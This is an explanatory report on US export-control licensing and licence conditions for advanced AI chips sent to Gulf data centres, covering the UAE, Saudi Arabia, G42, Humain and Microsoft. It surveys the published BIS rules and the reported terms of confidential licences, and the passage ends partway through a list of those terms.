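# US export-control conditions on AI chips for Gulf data centres: security testing, customer checks and enforcement

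## What are the US controls on AI chips, and why do they reach Gulf data centres?

The United States restricts exports of the processors used to train and run large artificial intelligence (AI) models. The restrictions are part of the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which govern trade in civilian goods that also have military uses. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces them. Since November 2023, exporters have generally needed a licence from BIS to send the most capable chips to the United Arab Emirates (UAE) or Saudi Arabia. As a condition of the licence, buyers must protect the chips, screen their users and report on both. Exports to some buyers in the UAE have needed no licence since July 2026. BIS keeps most licence texts confidential, so what the public knows about these conditions comes from published rules,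 statements by officials and companies, and the press.

### How the regulations follow a chip abroad

BIS's *Part 734*, which defines the scope of the EAR, keeps every US-origin item under BIS's jurisdiction wherever it is. A server shipped from California to Abu Dhabi is still subject to the EAR after it arrives. So is its later sale to another company in the UAE (an "in-country transfer") or its shipment to a third country (a "reexport"). The EAR also cover foreign-made goods if controlled American parts make up more than a set share of their value, usually 25%, or 10% for the most restricted destinations.

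Chips made outside the United States can fall under the EAR even if they contain no American parts. BIS's *§ 734.9 Foreign-Direct Product (FDP) Rules* extends the EAR to goods that are the "direct product" of specified American technology or software, and to goods made in a plant that is itself such a product. The law firm Morgan Lewis explains in *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026) that shipping such an item without a licence can break US law even if the item never entered the United States.

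Whether an item subject to the EAR needs a licence depends on what it is, where it is going, who will use it and for what. An operator that has never exported anything can still violate the regulations, because General Prohibition 10 forbids anyone to buy, store, use, finance or service an item while knowing that a violation has occurred, or is about to occur, in connection with it. "Knowledge" includes awareness of a high probability, so a data centre that installs servers despite strong signs of smuggling risks violating the regulations itself.

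A licence is BIS's permission for a particular transaction, and it covers only the items, parties and intended use that the exporter describes. For hardware, it also fixes a quantity and a dollar value. According to BIS's *§ 750.7 Issuance of licenses*, a licence normally lasts four years, and BIS can revoke it without notice. If the applicant lied or concealed a material fact, the licence is void from the day of issue.

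A licence exception, by contrast, is a standing permission in the regulations. An exporter whose shipment meets its terms can use it without applying for a licence. Exceptions cover, for example, shipments of limited value and some temporary exports.

A licence condition is a duty or limit that BIS attaches to an export licence, and breaching it violates the EAR. According to BIS's *Standard License Condition FAQs*, every licence includes a sentence extending the authorisation to the items, uses and parties in the application "unless limited by a condition set forth below". A US licence can place duties on an Emirati or Saudi company through conditions that BIS directs at parties other than the exporter, such as the company that will run the data centre. The exporter must send each of these parties its conditions in writing and, where the licence requires it, obtain a written acknowledgement.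 The exporter is responsible for all other conditions.

If licensed goods later qualify for a licence exception or no longer need a licence, § 750.7 also releases the exporter and the foreign recipient from licence conditions that would not otherwise apply. The goods remain subject to the EAR, and the release does not remove liability for earlier breaches.

### Which chips the controls cover

The EAR sort sensitive goods by classification number. Advanced AI chips fall under 3A090, and computers and circuit boards that contain them fall under 4A090, so the controls still apply when a chip is mounted in a server. Related entries ending in ".z" cover other products containing these chips, as BIS's *Frequently Asked Questions about Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements* (2026) confirms.

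Whether a chip is "advanced" depends mainly on a score called total processing performance (TPP). BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) sets out the formula:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate of multiply-accumulate operations, in trillions per second. In each operation, the chip multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a third. The bit length is the size of the input numbers. The formula includes a factor of 2 because manufacturers' datasheets count one multiply-accumulate as two operations. In practice, the formula is therefore the datasheet speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the bit length.

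Nvidia's H100, a widely used data-centre chip, performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so its score is 989 × 16, or about 15,800. Nvidia also advertises a speed about twice as high for "sparse" calculations, which skip some of the zeros in the data, but BIS counts only the "dense" figure. If a chip works at several bit lengths, BIS uses its highest score.

BIS reprinted the thresholds in a February 2025 correction to the same rule. A chip falls under 3A090.a, the more powerful class, if it scores at least 4,800, or if it scores at least 1,600 and has a performance density of at least 5.92. The H100 scores more than three times the 4,800 threshold. Performance density is the score divided by the area, in square millimetres, of the chip's advanced silicon, so the 3A090.a controls can also cover small but efficient chips. The class below, 3A090.b, covers chips with middling scores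 and densities. Chips that score under 4,800 fall outside both classes if their makers neither designed nor marketed them for data centres.

Because scores add up across chips, BIS can also use them to limit quantities. The LPP licence exception, which covers small purchases, limits each buyer to 26.9 million points a year, or about 1,700 H100s. Purchases from all exporters count towards the limit, and BIS defines the buyer as the ultimate parent company, so a group cannot get a larger allowance by buying through subsidiaries. An exporter must notify BIS before sending a shipment of 3.2 million points, or roughly 200 H100s.

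### How licensing came to the Gulf

BIS introduced the first of these controls, aimed at China, on 7 October 2022. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), in effect from 17 November 2023, extended the licence requirement to destinations in Country Groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, except those also in A:5 or A:6. The EAR sorts destinations into country groups by how freely controlled goods may go there. The D groups are restrictive. D:1 concerns national security, D:4 concerns missile technology, and D:5 lists countries under a US arms embargo, including China. Destinations in A:5 and A:6 receive more favourable treatment.

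The UAE and Saudi Arabia were both in D:4, a list that BIS maintained because of missiles, so their data centres came under chip licensing. The extension had more to do with China than with missiles. In its later account of these rules, BIS described Chinese efforts to obtain chips through transshipment and diversion, and to use data centres elsewhere that already had the chips.

BIS adopted a presumption of approval for licence applications covering most of the new destinations, and a presumption of denial for D:5 countries and Macau. The presumption of approval also did not extend to buyers with headquarters or an ultimate parent in those places. For the Gulf, the main effect was that BIS now had to approve each large sale and could set terms. *The United Arab Emirates' AI Ambitions*, by researchers at the Washington think tank CSIS who visited the UAE in late 2024, describes this as the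 Biden administration's strategy, which relied on American chips being good enough that foreign governments would accept conditions to get them.

The written law is now broader than what BIS enforces. It still requires a licence to export 3A090.a chips to any destination. That requirement comes from the January 2025 AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS said in May 2025 it would not enforce. BIS's head, Jeffrey Kessler, told Congress on 14 July 2026 that the administration no longer plans to replace the rule, according to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026).

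BIS does enforce the requirement for destinations in D:1, D:4 and D:5, except those also in A:5 or A:6. It also enforces it for any company that is headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in a D:5 country or Macau, wherever the company operates. A Chinese firm's subsidiary is therefore covered even in a country that otherwise needs no licence. Exporters had begun to ask whether this ownership test still applied after the retreat from the AI Diffusion Rule, and BIS confirmed that it did in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026). CM Trade Law therefore advises exporters to identify each customer's ultimate owner. Genuine data-centre operators that already have such chips may keep using them until further notice from BIS.

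Saudi Arabia remains in D:4, so chips for Saudi buyers need a licence. The Federal Register rule *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026) moved the UAE from D:4 to A:5 in July 2026 but kept the chip licence requirement for everyone there except government agencies and a list of approved companies.

### The companies and the projects

The central Emirati company is Group 42 Holding (G42). Its chair, Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed Al Nahyan, is also the UAE's national security adviser, and the government treats the company as a national champion in AI. Core42 is G42's cloud and computing business. MGX is an Abu Dhabi investment company that G42 founded in 2024 with the sovereign wealth fund Mubadala and a state-backed technology council. Its founders expected it to reach $100 billion in assets, and it has since invested in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. Saudi Arabia's counterpart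 to G42 is Humain, backed by the kingdom's Public Investment Fund.

Microsoft announced a $1.5 billion investment in G42 in April 2024 and runs AI data centres in the UAE. OpenAI is a partner in Stargate UAE, a data-centre project in Abu Dhabi that also involves Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and the Japanese investor SoftBank. The project is part of a planned 5-gigawatt campus. Nvidia is the main chip supplier for these data centres. EnterpriseAM, a business news outlet, reported in autumn 2026 that no rival yet matched Nvidia's Blackwell chips for training.

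Data-centre plans are usually stated in electrical power, which makes them hard to compare with export licences, which count chips. The Middle East Institute, a Washington think tank, estimates that each gigawatt requires roughly 500,000 chips. In November 2025 the Commerce Department approved up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips each for G42 and Humain. On that estimate, each approval would fill about 7% of one gigawatt, while the full 5-gigawatt campus would take some 2.5 million chips. The whole Middle East has about 1 gigawatt of data-centre capacity in operation and 2.2 gigawatts under construction, according to industry figures cited by EnterpriseAM. If the projects go ahead, the conditions are therefore likely to have to cover far more chips.

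G42's history explains some of Washington's caution. US national security officials had criticised the company's links with Chinese technology firms, including military and intelligence suppliers. G42 representatives told the CSIS researchers that the company had sold its holdings in ByteDance, xFusion and Honor in November 2023, and had scrapped Chinese hardware worth $1.7 billion to $2 billion, some of it from Huawei. Microsoft officials said their own staff had seen Huawei equipment being removed from G42 sites. Microsoft has a stake in the matter as an investor in G42, but its account is still better evidence than there is for the share sale. Bloomberg reported in July 2024 that the Chinese investments had gone to Lunate, a new Abu Dhabi fund that Sheikh Tahnoun also oversees.

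### What the conditions are meant to prevent

The oldest concern is diversion, in which chips end up in a place or with a user that the permission does not cover. In January 2025, BIS reported persistent attempts to get round the controls through intermediaries and shell companies, and acknowledged that the controls had not fully stopped chips from reaching China. A large, genuine data centre is in some ways a safer buyer than an unknown trading company, because it has a fixed address and a visible need for the hardware. But it also holds far more chips, so a few missing racks could be hard to notice.

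A barred company could use the chips without moving them by renting processing time from a data centre over the internet, either directly or through a front company. Export-control law was designed around shipments and does not neatly cover such remote access, though some of the EAR's restrictions on end uses can still apply. In May 2025 BIS warned data-centre operators with Chinese customers that access to advanced chips for training AI models could support military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction.

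A data centre may also hold model weights, the numbers a model acquires in training, which are probably the most valuable thing to steal there other than chips. An intruder who copies the weights of a leading American model can run it elsewhere without needing the chips used to train it. The CSIS researchers toured a G42 and Microsoft site where company representatives said the security matched normal US commercial standards. They found no evidence against that claim, but doubted whether commercial standards in either country would withstand state-sponsored attackers as models improve.

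BIS justifies its chip controls by the risk of military and surveillance use. In 2023 it wrote that advanced models could improve the design and use of weapons of mass destruction, other advanced weapons and high-tech surveillance systems. Its main worry was China, but a host government can also misuse computing power, and screening out Chinese customers would not prevent that. CSIS cites a 2025 *Wired* investigation into years of covert hacking and surveillance of journalists and activists by the Emirati government and DarkMatter, a state-controlled firm. DarkMatter was wound up after a scandal in 2019, and G42 reportedly absorbed large parts of it.

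The licence requirement alone gives BIS little control over any of these risks once the chips have arrived. Samar Ansari, a computer scientist at the University of Chester, argues in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) that chip controls rely on someone being able to verify how buyers use the chips after the sale, detect diversion through third countries and keep barred users off cloud services, but do not themselves provide these abilities. BIS uses licence conditions to try to get the buyer to provide them. The pairing below is an inference from the kinds of duty that BIS and the companies have made public, and individual licences may not contain every duty.

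| Risk | Kind of condition that answers it | What the condition is supposed to do |
|---|---|---|
| Diversion | Limits on location and resale; inventory reports; visits by US officials | Show that the chips are still where the exporter said they would be |
| Remote access by barred users | Know-your-customer checks, which establish who a customer is, who owns it and what it will do with the chips; independent audits of those checks | Keep barred companies and their fronts from renting computing time |
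| Theft of models or technology | Security standards for buildings, networks and staff; authorised test attacks | Find and close weaknesses before a real intruder uses them |
| Military or surveillance use | Bans on certain uses and users; customer screening; reports on use | Give the operator a duty to refuse such work, and BIS a breach to act on if it does not |

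## What duties have published US rules set for data centres abroad?

The licences for Gulf projects are confidential, so the duties that BIS has set for foreign data centres in its general rules are the best public evidence of what it asks for. BIS issued three such rules between October 2024 and January 2026, and drafted a fourth but withdrew it. Of these, only the January 2026 rule on chips for China is still in force, and it does not apply to the Gulf. A newer rule on remote access took effect on 19 November 2026 and covers data centres in the UAE and Saudi Arabia.

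### The 2024 programme for vetted data centres

A validated end user (VEU) is a foreign buyer that BIS has vetted in advance, so exporters need no separate licence for each shipment to it. BIS already ran such a programme for companies in China and India. In October 2024 it extended the programme to data centres through the Federal Register rule *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (2024). An operator could apply from any country to which advanced chips needed a licence, except those in Country Group D:5, so companies in the UAE and Saudi Arabia were eligible. BIS expected only about ten applications.

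The operator's government also had to give the US Commerce and State Departments assurances about the safe and secure use of the technology. A committee of officials from Commerce, State, Defense and Energy then assessed the operator, including its record on export controls and its relationships with foreign companies.

BIS's *Supplement No. 8 to Part 748* lists what applicants had to hand over. (The similarly named Supplement No. 8 to part 740 is a list of approved entities in the UAE.) Every applicant had to describe its ownership, subsidiaries, joint ventures and ties to governments or armed forces, and to sign a statement agreeing to on-site reviews by US officials. Data centres also had to provide:

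- a list of current and potential customers, unless the law or other exceptional circumstances prevented it
- an explanation of why they needed the controlled items, and how much computing power each use would take
- details of any business with companies on the Entity List, BIS's list of foreign parties that need a licence to receive specified US goods
- a description of physical and electronic security at each site, and of the rules on which employees could enter the building or log in
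- an information security plan covering cybersecurity, activity logs, staff and the handling of incidents
- an explanation of the network's design and of the companies providing services to it
- a plan for keeping Chinese equipment and vendors out of the supply chain
- an overview of their export-control training and compliance procedures.

Cloud providers also had to explain how they set up their systems for tenants and controlled tenants' access.

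Applicants had to describe their plans on all these subjects, but the supplement rarely set a standard for how good a plan had to be. The main exception was Chinese equipment, where the wording was so broad that, read literally, it covered a Chinese-made cooling fan as well as a Huawei network switch. BIS's explanation of the rule mentioned only "prohibited" technology and vendors, and in January 2025 BIS narrowed the wording to certain advanced chips and networking equipment.

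BIS planned to tailor the conditions to the risks of each case and set them out in a letter to each successful applicant. Its examples included security requirements, a ban on access for people working for Entity List companies, and a limit on the computing power a data centre could supply to countries of concern. The published rule is therefore better evidence of which subjects BIS cares about than of how much protection it requires.

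Approval also brought continuing duties. Every six months, the data centre had to send BIS an inventory of the items it had received, with the date of each delivery and the name of the recipient. In the same report, it had to explain how it was using its computing power and list its customers, with a description of what each one used. US officials could ask to see the records and visit the site.

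The operator could use the chips only at its own facilities in authorised locations. It could move them to another site in the same country if BIS had authorised that site for the same company, but it needed separate permission to send them abroad. It also had to tell BIS promptly about any material change to the information in its application. BIS could revise, suspend or revoke the status.

### What the AI Diffusion Rule required

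The Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule on 15 January 2025, days before it left office. The rule extended the licence requirement for the most powerful chips to the whole world, with exceptions for the United States and 18 partners. Every other country except the D:5 countries and Macau received a quota of 790 million points of processing performance for 2025 to 2027, or about 50,000 H100s. The UAE and Saudi Arabia were among the countries given this quota. A government could get up to twice as much by giving the United States security assurances.

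Companies could get around the national quota by obtaining VEU status. A company such as G42 could apply for "national" status, valid in one country, if its government had an arrangement with Washington. That status would have allowed it just over 5 billion points there by 2027, or about 320,000 H100s. American companies such as Microsoft could apply for "universal" status, which covered many countries, but they had to keep at least half of their AI computing power in the United States and no more than 7% in any one country outside the favoured group.

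In return for these larger allowances, operators had to follow the 19 paragraphs of Supplement No. 10 to part 748. Their full text is in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), an unofficial copy in an online archive of AI laws. BIS never enforced these requirements, but they remain the most detailed published account of what it thought a foreign data centre should do. The company that owned the chips had to apply. BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) explains that other companies involved, such as the building's owner or the firm guarding it, might have to give their own written assurances.

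#### Ownership and Chinese ties

BIS wanted no sign of ownership, control or influence linked to China, another D:5 country or Macau. It planned to judge this partly by the criteria the US government applies to contractors with access to classified information. The operator, its parent companies and its subsidiaries also could not have ties, including joint research, to the military and military-intelligence organisations that the EAR restrict.

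Even a foreign operator had to follow the US rules that limit Americans' investments in certain Chinese technology. It had to report Chinese holdings in its own shares, with an exception for very small stakes in companies listed on a stock exchange in the favoured group. It also had to show that it no longer depended on advanced chips or specified networking equipment from Chinese manufacturers. G42 had reported selling Chinese shareholdings and scrapping Huawei equipment more than a year earlier, so it had already begun making the kind of changes BIS now required.

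#### Cybersecurity and model weights

For cybersecurity, BIS used the standards of FedRAMP, the US government's programme for assessing the security of cloud services. Data centres had to meet FedRAMP's "High" requirements, which are drawn from the NIST 800-53 catalogue of security controls, plus nine more controls from that catalogue. One of the nine, CA-8(3), requires penetration tests in which testers try to get past the building's physical access controls.

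An outside assessor had to attest every year that the data centre met the NIST controls. BIS would accept only assessors that FedRAMP had accredited and that had already certified a cloud provider at the High level. The attestation covered only those controls. For ownership, customers and permitted uses, BIS relied on the operator to monitor itself and report any failure, and had the right to audit.

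The operator had to treat the weights of advanced AI models as highly sensitive. It had to store the unpublished weights of certain advanced models on dedicated devices and limit how fast data could leave through any interface that gave access to those weights. If the permitted rate would let someone extract the weights within six months, the operator had to restrict the interface to narrow, well-defined functions, such as answering users' questions.

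Suppose a model's weights take up one terabyte, or a trillion bytes. Six months is about 15.8 million seconds, so the threshold would be:

1,000,000,000,000 bytes ÷ 15,800,000 seconds ≈ 63,000 bytes per second

An ordinary file-transfer tool is much faster than that, so the operator could not have left one connected to the weights. A busy chatbot might also exceed the threshold, since 63,000 bytes is roughly 10,000 words of English text. BIS would still have allowed the chatbot if the operator had reviewed its interface and secured it against attempts to extract the model.

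The operator could run these models for customers in the Gulf but needed BIS's permission to train them there. It could fine-tune an existing model without permission if the fine-tuning took no more than 25% of the computing operations used in the original training.

#### Buildings, staff and supply chain

The building rules included parts of a US Defense Department standard for rooms that hold classified intelligence. BIS allowed no windows in the areas housing the servers. It also required either guards patrolling around the clock or a perimeter alarm system with a 15-minute response time.

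Staff vetting depended more on employment history than on nationality. The operator could not give unescorted access to anyone who had worked for the government, armed forces or intelligence services of a D:5 country or Macau, or for a company on the Entity List. People who had worked for other Chinese companies could have access after further checks on their continuing ties. The operator also needed a programme to detect insider threats, such as an employee who helps a barred customer use the chips.

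The operator and the chip supplier had to agree a security plan for deliveries that recorded who held the chips at each stage. The operator had to inspect and count the chips on arrival and report any theft, loss or tampering to BIS within 30 days. At the end of the chips' life, it had to wipe and dispose of them in a way that others could verify.

#### Uses and reports

BIS made the operator responsible for ensuring that nobody used the chips for human rights abuses or the repression of democracy, including through censorship or unlawful surveillance. This duty matters particularly in the Gulf, where the host government could itself misuse the chips. Neither the 2024 programme nor the January 2026 rule on China contains a comparable duty.

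Twice a year, the operator had to send BIS a count of its chips at each facility, including any that it had lost, damaged, moved or resold. Companies with national status also had to list their customers. However, BIS dropped the 2024 requirement to report how the data centre and each customer were using the computing power. The Diffusion Rule was much stricter about security than the earlier programme, but BIS would have learned less from it about what customers were doing.

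### From non-enforcement to repeal

Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the Diffusion Rule, and until January 2026 to comply with the main paragraphs on cybersecurity, buildings and staff. On 13 May 2025, BIS's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) announced that the Trump administration was abandoning the rule. BIS told its officials not to enforce it, and said it believed the rule would have stifled American innovation and damaged diplomatic relations.

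An announcement cannot repeal a regulation, so the text of the Diffusion Rule remained in the regulations. A year later, Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), found in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) that the rule was still legally in effect and that Commerce had not taken the steps needed to repeal it. Senator Elizabeth Warren placed the decision in the *Congressional Record* (2026).

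GAO also found that the decision not to enforce the Diffusion Rule was itself a rule, which Commerce should have submitted to Congress. GAO reasoned that the announcement applied to everyone and in practice suspended the Diffusion Rule's duties. It rejected Commerce's argument that the department was only telling the public how it would use its discretion.

According to Morgan Lewis, Kessler said in July 2026 that nothing would replace the Diffusion Rule. His prepared testimony, *FY27 BIS Budget* (2026), does not include this statement, so he may have made it in answer to a question. Four months later, however, BIS issued a new rule on remote access, which also formally rescinded the Diffusion Rule. The worldwide licence requirement, which had remained in the regulations unenforced for 18 months, is therefore no longer law.

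### The January 2026 rule on chips for China

The Trump administration also wrote its own duties for buyers in China. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), in force since 15 January 2026, replaced a presumption of refusal with case-by-case review of licence applications for Nvidia's H200 and similar chips. The policy covers chips that score below 21,000 points and have memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second, if the exporter ships them directly from the United States to China or Macau. It does not change the rules for the Gulf, but it is evidence of what the current administration is prepared to ask for in writing.

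The exporter must obtain a description of the recipient's know-your-customer procedures and send it to BIS. These procedures must stop barred users, such as military organisations, from using the chips over the internet. The exporter must also list any intended cloud customers that are located in China, Macau, Russia, Belarus, Iran, North Korea, Cuba or Venezuela, or have their headquarters or ultimate parent there. A recipient that rents out the chips may not transfer model weights trained on them to anyone not named in the licence, unless BIS agrees.

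Before each shipment leaves the United States, an independent laboratory must test the chips. The laboratory must have its headquarters in the United States and no financial stake in any party to the sale. It can choose a representative sample from each batch instead of testing every chip. It checks that the chips' processing performance, memory and connection speeds are no higher than the licence application states. These tests can reveal that an exporter is shipping chips that are too powerful, but they do not assess the security of the data centre that will receive them.

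The volume cap limits exports of a chip to China and Macau to 50% of what its maker has shipped to customers for use in the United States. BIS measures both amounts in total processing performance, from the time the chip first went on sale to American customers until the date of the application. For example, if Nvidia had delivered 1 million H200s in the United States, it could send at most 500,000 to China and Macau. The cap rises as US shipments grow.

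This rule requires much less site security than Supplement No. 10. The exporter must describe the recipient's physical security, but the published text does not require a FedRAMP standard, staff vetting or yearly outside attestation. On paper, the United States would have required more of an Emirati data centre under the Diffusion Rule than it now requires of a Chinese one. BIS can add conditions to each licence, so the difference may be smaller in practice.

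### The worldwide draft that BIS withdrew

In late February 2026, the Commerce Department sent a draft worldwide rule to other agencies for comment. It never published the text, so the details come from the press. According to Tom's Hardware's *US gov't revokes controversial AI hardware export rule*, which drew on Reuters reporting, the duties depended on the project's size, measured in Nvidia GB300 chips.

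Exporters of up to 1,000 chips would have received faster approval. For medium-sized projects, exporters would have needed clearance from Commerce before applying for a licence. The data centre's operator would have had to disclose its business activities and how it used its infrastructure, and to let US officials inspect the site. The largest projects, in which one organisation had at least 200,000 chips in a single country, would probably have needed direct negotiations with Washington and security assurances from the host government. Their operators would also have had to invest in American AI infrastructure.

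Under these thresholds, G42 and Humain, each with approval for up to 35,000 chips, would have been in the middle group. A single organisation running a tenth of the planned Abu Dhabi campus would have had about 250,000 chips, by the Middle East Institute's estimate, putting it in the top group. But the thresholds may have been provisional. The draft disappeared from the government's tracking system in March, and an American official told Reuters that it had never got beyond an early stage.

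### The remote access rule now in force

BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) is the broadest published rule that now applies to Gulf data centres. Exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre that they know provides, or will provide, more than 12 million points of computing power (about 760 H100s) to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in a D:5 country or Macau. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), linked data centres count together, so an operator cannot avoid the threshold by dividing its Chinese customers between sites. The rule exempts computing power used only for commercial recommendation systems, such as those of online shops.

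The exporter must obtain information about the data centre's customer checks, including whether anyone in a D:5 country or Macau directly or indirectly owns or controls its customers. If the data centre cannot or will not provide enough information, Holland & Knight expect BIS to presume that the exporter knew of the restricted use. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) describes a refusal more cautiously, as a warning sign that the exporter must resolve before shipping.

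The rule can also bind a data centre's operator after the chips arrive. An operator that starts using them to supply Chinese companies above the threshold needs BIS's permission. Legal 500's guide *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026) advises companies to check within 90 days whether their existing operations require authorisation.

BIS's legal power to do this is less certain. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that BIS had advised companies that the EAR did not cover providing computing power as a service. BIS had also supported a bill to expand its authority over remote access, apparently because it thought it needed a new law.

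BIS's summary of the new rule mentions no standards for buildings, staff or cybersecurity. Holland & Knight also report that the rule removed the data-centre VEU programme and the LPP exception for small purchases. If so, the two published texts that covered site security in most detail are no longer in force. Most of the security duties of a Saudi data centre, which still needs licensed chips, would then come from the conditions of its exporters' licences.

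| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Customers and uses | Site security | Reports, inspections and limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data-centre VEU programme, October 2024 | Removed in November 2026, according to Holland & Knight | Customer list in the application and in half-yearly reports | Applicant's own plans; no Chinese equipment | Half-yearly reports on inventory and use; on-site reviews |
| Supplement No. 10 in the AI Diffusion Rule, January 2025 | Never enforced; rescinded in November 2026 | Customer list for companies with national status; ban on human rights abuses | FedRAMP High and nine further controls; building and staff rules; yearly outside attestation | Half-yearly chip counts; BIS audits; quotas on computing power |
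| Rule on chips for China, January 2026 | In force for China and Macau | Description of customer checks; list of cloud customers linked to eight places | Description of physical security | Laboratory tests before each shipment; 50% volume cap |
| Draft worldwide rule, early 2026 | Withdrawn in March 2026 | Disclosure of business activities and use of infrastructure | No details reported | Site inspections for medium-sized projects; government assurances and US investment for the largest |
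| Remote access rule, November 2026 | In force worldwide | Exporter must obtain information on the data centre's customer checks | None in BIS's summary | Licence needed if Chinese and other restricted companies receive over 12 million points |

### Are the duties too burdensome?

Nvidia opposed the Diffusion Rule, according to Nextgov's *Commerce rescinds Biden-era AI export controls* (2025). Mondaq's *Trump Administration Charts New Path On AI Export Controls* (2025) reports that several prominent technology firms thought the rule would impede American companies without addressing the security concerns, although other AI companies supported it. Holland & Knight expect the new remote access rule to place a significant compliance burden on chip designers, exporters and data centres.

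Complying with Supplement No. 10 would clearly have been expensive, but there is little public evidence of how expensive. For the 2024 programme, BIS's official estimate relied on a general figure of 29.4 minutes per application, which can hardly include the time needed to write a cybersecurity plan. Compliance would have cost less for an American cloud provider that already meets FedRAMP High for its government customers than for a new Emirati or Saudi operator.

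The companies complained about the Diffusion Rule as a whole, including its quotas and worldwide licensing, so their complaints are weak evidence that the security duties in particular were too heavy. In July 2025, Senators Warren, a Democrat, and Rounds, a Republican, asked the administration to preserve the rule's incentives for companies to keep most of their computing power in the United States (Warren and Rounds, 2025). They also wanted to keep provisions that would prevent the misuse of exported technology, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Senators Call for Keeping Certain Parts of AI Diffusion Rule* (2025).

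Supporters can also argue that some of these duties save work. Exporters did not have to apply for a licence for each sale to a data centre that BIS had approved under the VEU programme. The Trump administration seems to accept that some burden is justified, since it included customer checks in both of its 2026 rules and site inspections in its withdrawn draft. That draft would also have spared the smallest buyers most of the work.

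Inspections and reports also take up officials' time. Kessler told Congress in July 2026 that BIS's enforcement staff had more cases and leads than they could handle. BIS had 25 enforcement officials overseas, and he asked for funding to increase that to 65.

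## What did the licences for Microsoft, G42 and Humain require?

No licence for a Gulf data centre is public. Reporters have described some terms of one that Microsoft received in 2024, and G42 has shown outside researchers a short list of its duties under its own licence. The US government's only disclosure about the November 2025 approvals is that G42 and Humain must meet "rigorous security and reporting requirements". Anything more specific comes from the companies or is an inference.

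### Why the licences are confidential

BIS issues licences under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which requires the government to withhold from the public the licences, the applications for them and the reports that companies file afterwards. These documents are also exempt from freedom-of-information requests. The Commerce Secretary can release the information if they decide that doing so is in the national interest. Applications name customers and planned orders, so companies have commercial reasons to want this protection.

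The Act puts this duty on the government and does not itself stop companies from describing their own licences, but Microsoft, G42 and Humain have described theirs only in general terms.

Congress can also make licence information public. Committees that oversee export controls can obtain it, and a committee can publish it after deciding that withholding it would be contrary to the national interest. The House Foreign Affairs Committee has done this for China. In the committee's *McCaul Shares Updated Data on Tech Transferred to Blacklisted Chinese Companies*, its then chairman, Michael McCaul, criticised BIS for approving more than $23 billion of licences for blacklisted companies. In November 2026 the committee released records of 879,868 AI chips that BIS had approved for Chinese buyers, including company names and quantities, according to Freedom Bunker's *Trump Admin Cleared 879,868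 Nvidia, AMD AI Chips For China* (2026). No similar release is known for the Gulf.

### Microsoft's agreement with G42

G42 made its first commitments to Washington before Microsoft invested in it. Bloomberg's *G42 Made Secret Pact to Divest From China Before Microsoft Deal* (2024) cites people familiar with the talks, who said that G42 and BIS reached an understanding in 2023 under which G42 agreed to reduce its presence in China or face possible punitive measures. A G42 representative told the CSIS researchers that the company had sold its Chinese holdings "willingly". Both accounts may be accurate, since G42 also wanted American chips.

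When Microsoft announced its investment in April 2024, the two companies also signed an Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement. Despite the name, the parties are Microsoft and G42. Microsoft (2024) described the agreement as binding and said that the companies had developed it in close consultation with the US and Emirati governments. In a later account, Microsoft said that it obliges both companies to meet or exceed US standards on:

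- cybersecurity and physical security
- export controls and technology transfer
- data protection and responsible AI
- know-your-customer (KYC) checks.

Microsoft also said it had consulted members of Congress from both parties and changed the agreement in response. The companies have not published the text, so it is unclear which US standards they chose. It is also unclear what BIS could do about a breach, but because the agreement is between two companies, BIS could probably punish a breach only if it also violated a licence condition or the EAR.

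CSIS cites reports that the deal bars G42 from using Microsoft's services or AI chips for surveillance and requires it to get Microsoft's permission before sharing the technology with other governments or armed forces. If so, Microsoft is enforcing limits on a company that it partly owns and whose board includes Microsoft's president, Brad Smith.

Removing Huawei equipment was one of the deal's main attractions for Washington. In June 2024 the White House technology adviser Tarun Chhabra called the partnership a positive development because it replaced Huawei with Microsoft (Lim, 2024, *The White House explains why it liked Microsoft's investment*). A G42 representative admitted to the CSIS researchers that a sizeable part of the scrapped equipment had already lost much of its value, so scrapping it probably cost G42 less than the quoted figure of up to $2 billion.

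The commitment also covered only G42. The Emirati telecoms company e& signed a new agreement with Huawei in February 2024 that extends to e&'s data centres. As of 2021, e& owned 40% of Khazna, the G42 subsidiary that builds Microsoft's AI data centres in the UAE. G42's promise therefore does not rule out Chinese suppliers in businesses linked to it, although this does not show that Huawei equipment is in Microsoft's data centres.

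### The reported terms of the 2024 licences

The Biden administration approved at least some chip exports to the UAE in 2024. Semafor's *How the UAE got the US to bless its AI ambitions* (2024) cited one person familiar with the matter as saying that G42 had received approval earlier that year and was starting to install Nvidia chips, including a sizeable order of H100s. In December, Axios' *Advanced AI chips cleared for export to UAE under Microsoft deal* (2024) reported a licence to export chips to a data centre that Microsoft operates in the UAE. One source said BIS had approved the licence in September.

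Axios gives the most specific public account of any Gulf licence. According to its unnamed sources, the licence contained these terms:

- Microsoft must deny access to the facility to people from the arms-embargoed countries in Group D:5 and to people on the Entity List.
- The restriction also covers anyone physically in China, the Chinese government and the staff of any organisation with headquarters in China.
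- People under US Treasury sanctions may not have access either. Only one source mentioned this term.
- Nobody may use the facility or its chips to train models for people from D:5 countries.

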